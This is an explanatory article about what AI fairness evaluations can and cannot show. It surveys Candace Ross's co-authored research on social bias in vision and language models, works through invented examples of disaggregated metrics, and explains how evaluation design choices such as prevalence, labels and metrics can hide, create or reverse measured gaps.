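# Candace Ross on what AI fairness evaluations can and cannot show

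## Who is Candace Ross, and what does a fairness evaluation measure?

Candace Ross is a computer scientist who studies how to test AI models, especially those that handle language and images together. Much of Ross's work concerns social bias, which includes tying groups of people to stereotypes and working better for some groups than for others. Ross and various co-authors have found such bias in the models they examined. They have also shown that choices that look like technical details can change, or even reverse, the result of a bias test.

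Ross trained at MIT under Boris Katz and completed a doctorate in 2022. *Learning Language with Multimodal Models* (Ross, 2022) starts by comparing language models with children. Children learn to talk from a fairly modest amount of speech and from the world around them, while language models need far more data and learn mostly from text. Ross trained programs to work out the meaning of sentences from captioned videos, and later with the help of a simulated robot. Bias comes up only at the end, where Ross asks how well a model generalises when the people in a picture or a sentence do not fit the associations it has learned.

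By then Ross had moved to Meta's AI research group. The latest record of Ross's post is from November 2025, when *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) listed Ross, still at Meta, among the organisers of the challenge, a contest in training language models on small amounts of text.

### The fairness papers

Ross co-wrote the first of them at MIT. In *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings*, Ross, Katz and Barbu (2020) asked whether models that learn from pictures as well as text carry the same biases as models that learn from text alone. The paper was published in 2021 at NAACL, a large conference on language technology. At Meta, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) changed the demographic words in a language model's training text and tested whether the resulting model was fairer, in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer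 NLP*.

Three papers on computer vision followed in 2023. *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities* (Hall, Gustafson and colleagues, 2023) looked for gender gaps in zero-shot models, which recognise objects from their names without training on labelled examples for the task. *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* (Hall, Chern and colleagues, 2023) examined how far such gaps depend on how testers measure them. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of 32,000 images for testing vision models. Ross then worked on image generators and geography in *DIG In* (2023) and *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024), both with Melissa Hall as first author.

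| Year | Paper | Subject | Ross's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Ross and colleagues | Bias in embeddings of language and images | First of three |
| 2022 | Qian and colleagues | Rewriting training text to reduce bias | Second of six |
| 2023 | Hall and colleagues | Gender gaps in zero-shot vision models | Last of five, one of two contact authors |
| 2023 | Hall and colleagues | Reliability of fairness tests for image classifiers | Sixth of seven, shared leadership credit |
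| 2023 | Gustafson and colleagues | FACET, an image set for fairness tests | Last of eight |
| 2023 | *DIG In* | Geographic gaps in generated images | Second of six |
| 2024 | *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* | How to evaluate image generators across regions | Third of six |

Fairness is only part of Ross's research. The *Candace Ross* page of the bibliography CSAuthors lists 29 works from 2018 to 2025, but that includes the thesis and two calls for papers, and it counts the zero-shot study twice. Several of the other works are also about testing. In 2025, Vipul Gupta, Ross and colleagues cut three question-answering benchmarks by 48% on average, dropping questions that were easy, nearly duplicated others, or had likely leaked into training data. Scores on the shortened tests agreed better with human rankings of the models, according to the abstract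 on the *Candace Ross* page of the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-technology papers.

The models in the fairness papers are old by 2026 standards, so the findings about particular models are now historical, but researchers still cite the papers. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites the 2021 study of embeddings, and *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites both FACET and the zero-shot study.

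### How far shared papers show one person's views

Apart from the thesis, everything described above is joint work. Ross also presented at NAACL in 2021, but no interview or essay has turned up in which Ross alone sets out a view of fairness. The positions described here therefore come from the papers and should be credited to Ross and the co-authors together.

Author lists give some indication of what Ross contributed to a paper. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is often a senior colleague who guided it, but the convention is loose. A note in the paper on reliable assessments explicitly credits Ross and Nicolas Usunier equally with leading the research and engineering. Ross is listed last of eight authors on FACET, which is much weaker evidence of Ross's role.

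Ross is the only author shared by the 2022 paper on training text and the 2023 paper on reliable assessments, and both include much the same warning. Qian and colleagues caution that their models look fairer than earlier ones, but that this "by no means guarantees they are completely 'fair.'" Hall and colleagues call their measurements insufficient to certify fairness. Because the warning recurs with different co-authors, it seems safe to say that Ross holds this view.

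This view may not have begun with Ross, because colleagues at Meta were writing similar things. In a 2022 Meta AI post that Ross did not co-write, Priya Goyal and Usunier wrote that whether a system is fair "cannot be summarized by just a few numbers". *ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023) compares six bias and toxicity measures on five families of language models. It could easily be mistaken for Ross's work, because three of its ten authors had worked with Ross on the 2022 paper, but Ross was not an author.

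### The basic measures, on an invented example

A fairness evaluation tests whether a model treats or serves groups of people differently. Suppose a model flags photographs that contain a necktie. A tester collects 1,000 photographs of men and 1,000 of women to find out whether it works equally well for both.

Someone first has to assign each photograph a group label. The people pictured have seldom had a say in this, so the label usually records a perceived attribute, meaning a trait as an observer judged it. For this reason, Hall and colleagues write of "perceived-gender labels" in their zero-shot study. FACET's annotators likewise recorded perceived gender presentation and perceived skin tone.

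Suppose the test comes out like this:

| | Photographs of men | Photographs of women |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Contain a necktie | 300 | 50 |
| Contain a necktie, and the model flags it | 270 | 30 |
| Contain no necktie, but the model flags one | 14 | 19 |

Prevalence is the share of a group's photographs that contain the object, here 30% for men and 5% for women. It depends on the test set, not on the model.

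The true positive rate is the share of photographs with a necktie that the model flags. It is 270 out of 300 for men, or 90%, and 30 out of 50 for women, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of photographs without a necktie that the model flags. It is 14 out of 700 for men and 19 out of 950 for women, or 2% for both. Precision is the share of flagged photographs that contain a necktie. It is 270 out of 284 for men, or about 95%, and 30 out of 49 for women, or about 61%.

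Disaggregated measurement means computing a score separately for each group and then comparing the results. The difference between two groups' scores is the disparity. Here the disparity in true positive rate is 30 percentage points, because the model misses four in ten women who wear a necktie but only one in ten men who do.

Suppose the model also looks for handbags, and flags 90% of those in photographs of women and 60% of those in photographs of men. Averaged over neckties and handbags, the true positive rate is 75% for each group. The overall disparity is therefore zero, even though the rate is 30 points lower for women on neckties and 30 points lower for men on handbags.

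Hall and colleagues found this in three zero-shot models, CLIP, Detic and LSeg, which they tested on 25,215 photographs and 408 kinds of object. They scored the models on each object by average precision, which summarises precision over all the thresholds at which a model could flag the object. Many objects showed clear gaps. The models recognised neckties better in pictures of men, for example. Averaging over all the objects, as is commonly done in reports on vision models, largely hid these gaps. The researchers warn that the average can "lend a false assurance of model consistency across demographic groups".

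Scoring each object separately can leave few photographs for each score. The invented test contains only 50 women with neckties, so chance alone could easily move the 60% by ten points or more. Hall and colleagues left out any object that appeared in fewer than 50 images for either group, which makes the remaining scores steadier but leaves the rarer objects untested.

### Testing the representation instead of the result

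Some fairness evaluations examine a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words, sentences or images, rather than testing what it can find. CLIP, for instance, turns a photograph into one list and the name of an object into another, then measures how closely the two point in the same direction. This measure, called cosine similarity, lets CLIP look for a necktie without special training, because a higher similarity means a stronger match.

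Testers can compare words with words in the same way. Aylin Caliskan and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2017, modelled on a psychological test of people's automatic associations. For a word *w* and two sets of words *A* and *B*, they compute

*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = average similarity of *w* to the words in *A* − average similarity of *w* to the words in *B*.

Let *A* be words about careers and *B* words about families. If "man" has an average similarity of 0.5 to the career words and 0.3 to the family words, its score is the difference, 0.2. If "woman" has an average similarity of 0.4 to both, its score is 0. In these embeddings, "man" is therefore closer to careers than "woman" is. A full association test scores many words for each group, then divides the difference between the groups' average scores by the standard deviation to get an effect size. Ross and colleagues extended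 the method to grounded embeddings, which a model computes from language and an image together.

Researchers can run an association test on a model before anyone has decided what the model is for, which is an advantage because many products may be built on the same base model. But a skewed embedding does not by itself show that the model will make errors in use, such as missing a necktie when a woman is wearing it. Qian and colleagues describe the evidence on whether association tests agree with tests of bias in specific tasks as mixed. Some researchers found that removing bias from the base model helped in later tasks, while others found no correlation between bias in the base model and bias in the task.

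### Is the model biased, and does the test measure it?

Suppose engineers repair the necktie model so that it finds 45 of the 50 neckties on women. Its detection rate is now 90% for both women and men, and its false positive rate is still 2% for both, so these two measures show no difference between the groups.

The model's precision, however, differs between men and women. It remains 95% for men, but for women the model now flags 45 photographs correctly and 19 wrongly, which gives 70%. A tester who looked only at precision would report a disparity of 25 points in a model that makes errors at the same rate for both groups. The gap comes from the test set, in which neckties are six times as common among the men. If the tester chose photographs so that neckties were equally common in both groups, the gap would disappear.

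The 70% figure is accurate, and someone searching a real archive with that mix of photographs would get more false hits among the women. But the figure is misleading as a measure of the model itself. Hall and colleagues argue in their paper on reliable assessments that testers should either compare true and false positive rates or give every group the same proportion of positive and negative examples.

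Whether a model is biased is a separate question from whether a test measures that bias validly. A test can hide a real gap, as the average over neckties and handbags did, or show a gap that no longer exists, as precision did after the engineers had removed it.

Researchers call the second matter construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. Ross has also worked on it outside fairness. *What makes a good metric?* (2024), a study of scores for how well a generated image matches its description, sets out some minimal requirements. Such a score should respond to both the image and the text, and known shortcuts should not affect it. By the same reasoning, a fairness score should respond to how a model treats people and should not change when only the number of neckties changes. The necktie labels can also be wrong. Hall and colleagues found that annotators of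 one widely used image collection had labeled hair ties as neckties much more often in pictures of women than in pictures of men, so a model that does not detect a necktie there is arguably correct.

With language models, it can be harder to tell which test to trust. Qian and colleagues compared RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, with FairBERTa, a version they trained on rewritten text in which, for example, "women like shopping" might become "men like shopping". One of their tests, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped one, so the ideal score is 50%. Another, HolisticBias, measures how often swapping one description of a person for another significantly changes the probability the model assigns to a sentence, so a lower score is better.

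For the larger pair of models, the two tests gave conflicting results on race and age. On race, FairBERTa scored slightly better than RoBERTa on HolisticBias (27.6% to 28.4%) but worse on CrowS-Pairs (57.6% to 53.9%). On age, the pattern was reversed, with FairBERTa scoring worse on HolisticBias (41.7% to 36.4%) and better on CrowS-Pairs (63.2% to 66.7%). Qian and colleagues suspect that noisy data in CrowS-Pairs accounts for some of the inconsistency. The tests may also measure different things, in which case both could be right.

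## Do biases in language and images cancel out or add up?

A model trained on photographs and captions learns associations from both, and these may differ. If the captions associate doctors with men but the photographs show many women doctors, the images might reduce the bias from the text. They might also add biases of their own. In their 2021 paper, Ross and colleagues measured bias in grounded embeddings to find out which happens. They found at least as much bias as earlier researchers had found in text-only embeddings, and images that contradicted a stereotype did little to reduce it.

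### One association test becomes several

The researchers started from the usual association test, which gives each word *w* the score *s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) defined earlier. For two groups of words, *X* and *Y*, the effect size is

*d* = (average *s* over *X* − average *s* over *Y*) / (standard deviation of *s* over all the words in *X* and *Y*).

With career words as *A* and family words as *B* again, "man" might score 0.2, "father" 0.1, "woman" 0 and "mother" −0.1. The average is 0.15 for the male words and −0.05 for the female words, a gap of 0.2. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.11, so *d* is about 1.8, which is very large because *d* cannot exceed 2 when the groups are the same size.

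A large effect can still be due to chance. To check, testers shuffle the words between the groups and count how often a gap at least as large appears. Four words can be split into two pairs in only six ways, so even this gap would appear by chance one time in six. Ross and colleagues called a result significant when that probability was below 5%.

Pictures complicate the test. For the words "man", "woman", "lawyer" and "teacher", a text-only model gives four embeddings, one per word. A grounded model computes each embedding from a word and a picture together, so "lawyer" has a different embedding with a picture of a woman lawyer than with a picture of a man who teaches. "Man" and "woman" can each be paired with a picture of a man or a woman, which makes four embeddings. "Lawyer" and "teacher" can each be paired with a picture of a man or a woman in either job, which makes eight more. These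 twelve embeddings allow many comparisons, and the researchers picked three.

In the first test, they pair the job words with pictures of both men and women doing those jobs. This averages out the gender in the pictures, so any remaining gap between "man" and "woman" is a general association in the model.

In the second test, they compare "man" only with pictures of men at work and "woman" only with pictures of women at work. If the model relied on the pictures, a picture of a woman lawyer should bring "woman" as close to "lawyer" as "man" is. Not all the pictures contradict the stereotype, because the women also appear as teachers, so the test measures whether balanced pictures produce a balanced score.

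The third test is meant to separate the contributions of language and vision. In one version, the researchers keep the word "man" and swap the pictures of men at work for pictures of women at work, then do the reverse for "woman". A large change in the result means the pictures matter. In the other version, they repeat the second test after hiding either the relevant words or the people in the pictures.

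### What the tests found

The tests require photographs of every combination. For one stereotype, that means Black women and white women in both aggressive and relaxed poses. The researchers first searched COCO and Conceptual Captions, two standard collections of captioned images that had been used to train the models. They could build only two of their 13 bias tests from these, both on gender, because neither collection had enough variety for any test involving race. They found the remaining images through Google Images, bringing the full set to 10,228. Ross and colleagues suspect that the same lack of variety helps explain why learning from images did not reduce bias, though they did not test this.

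They examined VisualBERT, ViLBERT, LXMERT and VL-BERT, four models from 2019 that extend the language model BERT to images. These are some of the effect sizes for single words, using the Google pictures:

| Association | Pictures | VisualBERT | ViLBERT | LXMERT | VL-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men/women with career/family | Both groups | 0.57 | 1.04 | 0.55 | 1.61 |
| | Matching group only | 1.05 | 1.09 | −0.20 | 1.97 |
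| Men/women with occupations | Both groups | 0.02 | 0.86 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| | Matching group only | −0.77 | 0.05 | 1.33 | −1.74 |
| European American/African American names with pleasant/unpleasant | Both groups | 0.23 | 0.31 | −0.16 | 1.37 |
| | Matching group only | 1.55 | 1.03 | 0.60 | 1.34 |

Matching pictures weakened or reversed the link between gender and occupations, but they strengthened the racial association in three of the four models.

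The overall counts are just as mixed. Each experiment has 156 results, from 13 tests on three kinds of embedding in four models. Chance alone would make about eight of them significant. In the paper's summary table, 83 are significant in the first experiment and 84 in the second. The number of significant results fell from 32 to 30 for gender and rose from 51 to 54 for race.

This is hard to reconcile with a caption in the same paper, which reports fewer significant results in the second experiment and concludes that visual evidence helps. There may also be a copying error, because the row on gender, science and the arts has the same eleven values in both experiments. Going by the counts, the matching pictures made no difference overall, which supports the paper's main conclusion, that seeing women in a job does little to remove the bias, better than its remark that the pictures "somewhat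 attenuated" it.

The claim that grounded embeddings are at least as biased as textual ones has weaker support. Ross and colleagues compared their results with published figures for text-only models, which differed from theirs in other ways besides lacking images. Srinivasan and Bisk (2021), in *Worst of Both Worlds*, made a closer comparison, between VL-BERT and BERT itself. They hid the name of an object in a caption such as "The man is drinking beer" and measured the probability each model assigned to the missing word.

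Training with images shifted the gender association towards men for most of the 40 objects tested. This strengthened the association between men and briefcases but weakened the one between women and purses, so the two sources of bias did not simply add up. VL-BERT still associated purses with women strongly enough to override what was in the picture.

### Is the bias in the words or in the pictures?

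Ross and colleagues changed their answer between versions of the paper. In the 2020 preprint, they tested two models, ran no experiment that hid words or people, and concluded that language dominates. For the 2021 version, they added two models and that experiment, and concluded that language and images both contribute, in proportions that depend on the model. The older text still circulates online, so it matters which version a reader quotes.

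The hiding experiment justifies the change. For ViLBERT, the effect size for race and competence was 1.10 with the words hidden and 1.15 with the people hidden. For LXMERT it was 1.33 and 1.29. Either source was enough to produce nearly the whole effect, which means that the experiment cannot divide the bias into shares. VL-BERT behaved differently. Its association between race and pleasantness was 0.95 with the people hidden and practically zero with the words hidden, so there the bias came from language. (Those last figures are in a column that the paper labels ViLBERT a second time, evidently by mistake.)

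The revised paper keeps part of the older conclusion. Only 12% of the tests showed a significant change when the researchers swapped the pictures, and the researchers still interpret this as a sign that language contributes more than vision. They give effect sizes for only two models in this analysis.

### Do association tests predict harm?

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether association scores for word embeddings predict bias in the systems that use them. They increased or reduced the bias in the embeddings and trained systems on each version, some to work out whom a pronoun refers to and others to detect hate speech in English or Spanish.

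Across hundreds of trained models, the researchers compared association scores with gaps in the systems' performance between groups. The two correlated fairly well in a handful of conditions, but most conditions showed no correlation or even a negative one. The researchers advise engineers to test the application itself.

However, the association tests and the task tests had used different words, so they may have measured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the analysis with the same words in both kinds of test. The correlation becomes moderate to high for pronouns but remains weak or absent for hate speech.

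*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) offers similar evidence. A different measure of bias inside a language model had correlated strongly with bias in a task when researchers ran both on the same dataset. On another dataset, the correlation almost disappeared (*r*² = 0.025).

An association score may therefore predict harm when the tester matches it closely to the model's eventual use. Needing that match removes much of the score's appeal, which was that a tester could run it before knowing the use. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) also points out, in its review of earlier work, that a model's score may improve without its behavior changing.

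The experiments on pronouns and hate speech involved no images, so they do not refute the 2021 results. But Ross and colleagues raise a similar doubt themselves. They measured embeddings of single words, whole sentences, and words within sentences, and they write that it is unclear which kind "finds biases that are more consequential" for a finished system.

The results depend heavily on the kind of embedding tested. In the first experiment, 36 of the 52 results for words within sentences were significant, against 23 for single words and 24 for whole sentences. For VisualBERT, the association of men with careers was 0.57, −0.18 or −0.61, depending on the kind of embedding, so a tester who tried only one could have reported a stereotype or its reverse. The researchers tested only base models and left open how further training for a task would affect the results.

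### From embeddings to errors

The 2023 study of zero-shot models avoids part of this problem, because Hall and colleagues measured how well the models recognised objects. CLIP classified whole images, Detic drew boxes around objects, and LSeg labelled every pixel. Averaging over objects largely hid the gender gaps described earlier, but the gap for a given object often favoured the same gender in all three models.

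To check whether the gaps were specific to one image collection, the researchers repeated the test on COCO. For 20 objects with CLIP and 15 with Detic, the gap exceeded five points in the same direction in both collections. This is decent evidence that these particular gaps come from the models and not from one set of images, though COCO had only 1,412 usable pictures.

Detic and LSeg were also better calibrated for one gender than the other on many objects, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. The researchers left CLIP out because its scores in this task are not probabilities. Uneven calibration can cause problems in a product that acts only above a fixed level of confidence, because the same threshold then corresponds to different levels of accuracy for different genders.

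Hall and colleagues then compared the gaps with gender bias in word2vec, a set of word embeddings from 2013 trained only on text. They found that the vision models tended to be better at recognising an object beside men if its name was closer to words for men in word2vec. The researchers infer that language can carry social bias into vision models.

The match is suggestive, but none of the three models includes word2vec, and the photographs and their labels could also explain the match. For example, annotators had labelled some halter swimsuits as neckties, and hair was more prominent in pictures of one gender than the other.

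Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025), in *Freeze and Reveal*, looked for the source of bias more directly by reducing it in the vision part and the text part separately. The vision part was more biased in CLIP, while the text part was more biased in PaliGemma2, a newer model from Google. This agrees with the 2021 hiding experiment, in which the source also varied from model to model.

### What images do to current models

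Newer models can answer questions about a picture, so testers can ask the same question with and without the picture. Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, tested 23 open models this way on 12,640 scenarios. They started from BBQ, a text benchmark with questions such as which of two people who were late for a board meeting was the secretary, when the model is told only that one is a man and the other a woman. The right answer is "unknown". In the visual version, the model gets a generated picture of the two people and can choose the person on the left, the person on the right or "unknown".

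With text alone, the models gave the neutral answer 79% of the time on average. With pictures, the average fell to 50%. Every model got worse, but the size of the drop varied widely. Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell by about 10 points and InternVL3.5-38B by 52. Larger models did better in some model families but not in others.

In a separate check, each of seven models could tell which person had the relevant trait at least 90% of the time, so failure to recognize the trait in the images does not explain the drop. LLaVA-OneVision-7B was right 93% of the time but gave the neutral answer in only 8% of cases.

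Pictures made the models much more likely to guess a person, but when they did guess, they chose the stereotypical person somewhat less often, 73% of the time compared with 85% for text. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate that stereotypical answers rose from about 18% to about 36% of all answers.

Some of the drop may come from the test itself. When the input changes, the answer options also change, from descriptions of the people to "left" and "right". BBQ has also been public since 2022, so developers may have trained their models to handle its wording cautiously. Because "unknown" is always the correct answer, *Melange* cannot show whether a model would ignore clear evidence against a stereotype, which the second experiment of 2021 tested.

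Other recent comparisons also find more bias when images are involved. *Edu-MMBias* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, showed almost no bias when it read descriptions of students, but clear bias on race, health and social class when it saw images. The paper's proposed explanation is that images bypass safeguards developers built for text.

In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, the gender bias score in story writing was 21.43 for a text-only Qwen2.5 model and 27.32 for its vision-language counterpart. The gap could come from the picture or from the extra training on images. *Melange* favours the first explanation, because it tested the same model with and without a picture.

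However, images do not always influence models more than words do. In *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe current models as still prone to follow language cues that contradict an image, though they study errors in general, not social bias.

A model's bias can also change direction from one set of images to another. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested six models on captioning two sets of images, and three favoured men on one set and women on the other.

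The same researchers could also shift a model's bias in either direction by showing it a few captioned examples first. When MiniCPM-o 2.6 chose between "his" and "her" for people at work, its error rate was initially 27.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. After eight examples that showed only women, it was 27.2 points higher for men. The images mattered as well as the captions, because replacing the example photographs with generated images while keeping the same captions reduced the bias in most of the models.

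## How much can the design of an evaluation change its result?

Testers can reverse the result of a fairness evaluation without changing the model. In their paper on reliable assessments, Hall and colleagues tested CLIP repeatedly on the same two collections of photographs, with small changes to the method each time. Some gender gaps disappeared and others switched direction. The paper covers models that identify many kinds of object in one photograph, and sets out seven choices that anyone testing such a model has to make: three about data, two about the metric and two about sampling.

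### Data: photographs, groups and words

Labelling photographs specifically for a fairness evaluation is expensive. Reusing an existing collection is cheaper, but those collections were made for other purposes. When Hall and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one object-recognition collection with annotations of people's traits. Classifiers had labelled its objects, and the labels probably reflected the classifiers' biases. The researchers therefore reused Visual Genome and COCO, in which people had labelled the objects.

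Next, testers have to divide the photographs into groups. Neither collection has labels for gender, so the researchers inferred it from words such as "girl" or "father" in Visual Genome's tags and COCO's captions. Annotators use such words inconsistently, and may write "female doctor" for a woman but only "doctor" for a man. In Visual Genome they also tagged many pairs of animals as "mother" and "child", so a picture of a bear and her cub could count as a picture of a woman. The researchers left out photographs with words for both genders, which made the groups clearer but the test less inclusive.

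The third choice about data is how to match the collection's labels to the model's vocabulary. If photographs are labeled "parking lots" and the model has no such category, a tester might accept "garage" or "parking meter" as the right answer. A loose match keeps more objects in the test, but the model may lose marks for a difference in wording.

### Metric and sampling: the effect of prevalence

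The necktie example showed that precision can differ between groups even when the model's error rates do not. The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a group has *N* photographs and a share α of them contains the object, so α is the prevalence. With a true positive rate of TPR and a false positive rate of FPR, the model flags TPR × α*N* photographs correctly and FPR × (1 − α)*N* wrongly. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags, and *N* cancels out:

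precision = α TPR / (α TPR + (1 − α) FPR).

Take a model with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 for everyone:

| Prevalence (α) | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

If the object appears in half of one group's photographs and a tenth of the other's, precision differs by 42 points. Accuracy, the share of all photographs that the model gets right, also depends on prevalence, because it equals α TPR + (1 − α)(1 − FPR). In this example, accuracy is higher for the second group, even though precision is lower. Accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a model finds rare objects, since at a prevalence of 0.1 a model that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate, which is higher than this model's accuracy.

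The formula also shows why a model usually cannot be equal on every metric. If a model has the same true and false positive rates for two groups but prevalence differs between them, its precision must differ too, unless it makes no false positives or never finds the object. Hall and colleagues mention such incompatibilities and leave open which metric is best, beyond the advice described earlier to compare precision only at equal prevalence.

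Testers must also decide whether to set a threshold, the score above which the model counts an object as present. True and false positive rates require one, but CLIP's scores have no natural cut-off. Average precision covers all thresholds, which helps explain its popularity, but it depends on prevalence just as precision does. The area under the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, requires neither a chosen threshold nor equal prevalence. The researchers describe this metric but did not use it in their case studies. They note that testers often prefer average precision when few photographs contain the object.

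Sampling requires deciding how many examples an object needs to stay in the test and whether to control for differences in what appears alongside each group. The ratio of photographs with and without an object is fairly easy to control, but other differences are harder. For instance, suits and ties may appear together more often in pictures of men. The researchers fixed only the ratio and think exact control of such combinations is probably infeasible.

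### What happened to CLIP's gender gaps

Hall and colleagues started from the method of the earlier zero-shot study, which left 364 kinds of object in Visual Genome and 72 in COCO, and changed it in steps. In Visual Genome, they ignored gender words attached to very small figures, whose gender presentation an annotator can hardly see. They also dropped the words for parents and children that annotators had used for animals. Finally, for both men and women, they sampled one photograph with the object for every five without it, and repeated this random draw 250 times to estimate the margin of error.

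The first changes affected true and false positive rates most. The gap in false positives for wristlets, for example, was significant under one rule for small figures but not under another. The researchers suspect the thresholds were responsible. They had picked each object's threshold using a fifth of the photographs, so removing some photographs could change it. Gaps for some animals, such as bears, shrank after the researchers removed the words for parents and children.

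Fixing the ratio had by far the larger effect on average precision. CLIP had seemed better at recognising umbrellas, dresses and hair in pictures of women, but these gaps shrank or vanished. The gap reversed for earrings and helmets. Averaged over all objects, the original method showed no significant difference between pictures of men and women, while the revised one showed that CLIP worked better on pictures of men, in both collections.

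This casts some doubt on the zero-shot study, which Hall and Ross had also written. That study compared average precision between groups with unequal prevalence, so some of the gaps it found may reflect how common the objects were in pictures of men and women. The same problem could affect the reported link with word2vec. If an object appears mostly with men, its average precision will tend to be higher for men, and its name may also be closer to words for men in word2vec, even if the model makes no more errors on women.

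### What happened to the gaps between continents

In a second case study, Hall and colleagues tested two image classifiers, ViT and TResNet, on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from around the world. They grouped the photographs by continent. Uploaders had supplied the country for each photograph, so these group labels were much more reliable than the gender labels.

Many of the largest gaps were based on very few photographs. Africa had one photograph of a musical instrument and Europe had seven, while Africa had two of dishwashers and Asia had four. The researchers dropped objects with fewer than 30 photographs per continent and fixed the ratio at four photographs without the object for every one with it. Gaps then tended to shrink for both models. For bookcases, the fixed ratio also changed which model had the larger gap, so a buyer's choice of the fairer model could have depended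 on the ratio.

The way labels were matched also affected the result. The researchers compared two lists that earlier teams had used to translate Dollar Street's labels into the models' categories. One translated "roofs" as "roof" and "bikes" as "bicycle", while the other used "tile roof" and "all-terrain bike". ViT's gap for Africa was larger with the narrower list, so part of that gap depends on which answers are counted as correct.

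### When the same word means different things

Large gaps remained for some objects even under the improved method, so Hall and colleagues looked at the photographs. They found four kinds of trouble with the labels:

- **Some things are hard to picture.** "Background" and "measure" are fairly abstract, and many photographs labelled "measure" show the steps of a staircase.
- **Some objects are impossible to make out.** Annotators labelled dresses on women where the picture could equally show a shirt, and handbags where only a strap was visible.
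- **One word can have several valid meanings.** "Base" is more often a baseball base in pictures of men and the bottom of an object in pictures of women. About 30% of the showers photographed in Asia are a bucket or basin, compared with less than 5% in Europe.
- **Some labels are wrong.** Besides the hair ties labelled as neckties, many Asian photographs of "toilet paper" show a source of water and no paper.

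A model that fails to recognise a bucket shower has learned too narrow an idea of a shower, which is a real failing for people who wash that way. But a model that detects no toilet paper in a photograph of a water bucket is right. Both results count as errors in the score, and only someone who looks at the pictures can tell them apart.

Based on these findings, the paper recommends that testers match prevalence when they use average precision, report results for each object separately, drop objects with too few photographs, and check by hand any group labels they have inferred from existing annotations. It also recommends that people who build collections define labels more explicitly, widen definitions that reflect only one group's way of life, and tell annotators what to do when an object is out of view.

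The researchers warn that such measurements cannot certify fairness. That warning still applies after these improvements, because the group labels are crude, particularly for gender, and the choice of metric is still unsettled. The researchers recommend using the measurements to find errors worth examining and to track progress.

### Does equal prevalence make a test less realistic?

Men and women do not wear neckties equally often, so a test in which they do may seem artificial. Hall and colleagues acknowledge this, listing the choice as a trade-off between controlling for confounders and "distribution shift", a mismatch between the test and the data a model is used on. They still favour control, because in most collections the share of photographs with an object is "a question of dataset construction".

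That is a good answer for a general test of a model, because keeping Visual Genome's share of neckties would not make the test match any particular product. It is a weaker answer for a company that knows what its users' photographs look like, because those users will see any extra false hits. Such a company needs error rates to judge the model and precision at the prevalence in its users' photographs to judge the product.

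### Does the same problem arise with text?

In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian and colleagues tried to reduce bias but had trouble determining how far they had succeeded. They paid 524 crowdworkers to rewrite passages so that a person's gender, race or age changed, which produced 98,583 pairs of texts. They used these pairs to train a program that rewrites text automatically, then used the program to produce the training text for two versions of FairBERTa, one trained on 16 GB of text and the other on 160 GB.

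They compared the models on CrowS-Pairs, HolisticBias and a set of association tests. On gender, CrowS-Pairs and HolisticBias both favoured FairBERTa at both sizes. The share of significant association tests also fell, from 60% to 36.7% for the larger models. The results on age were much less clear. With 16 GB of text, FairBERTa did better than RoBERTa on HolisticBias (38.9% to 42.9%) but far worse on CrowS-Pairs (63.2% to 50.6%, where 50% is ideal). With 160 GB, both results reversed, as described earlier. A team that used only one test and one size could have reported that rewriting the text reduced age bias or increased it, depending on which test and size they chose.

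The researchers also proposed a measure called the fairscore, the percentage of a model's answers that change when the program rewrites references to people in the input. Lower is better. When they trained the larger RoBERTa for specific tasks using rewritten examples, its average fairscore improved from 4.66 to 3.23. But its score worsened from 4.03 to 6.45 on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another. The average doesn't show this, much as it didn't show the gaps for individual objects in photographs. The fairscore may also make these models look fairer than they are, because the same program rewrote both their training examples and the test.

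Qian and colleagues point out a deeper limitation: the fairscore treats every change of answer as unfair. Some definitions of hate speech cover only attacks on minoritised groups. Under such a definition, a hateful sentence about women may stop being hate speech when the program makes it about men, in which case a model is right to change its answer. The researchers conclude that FairBERTa is generally fairer than RoBERTa, but that the measures behind this claim are imperfect and often disagree. They call the question of how best to measure fairness in language models "far from settled".

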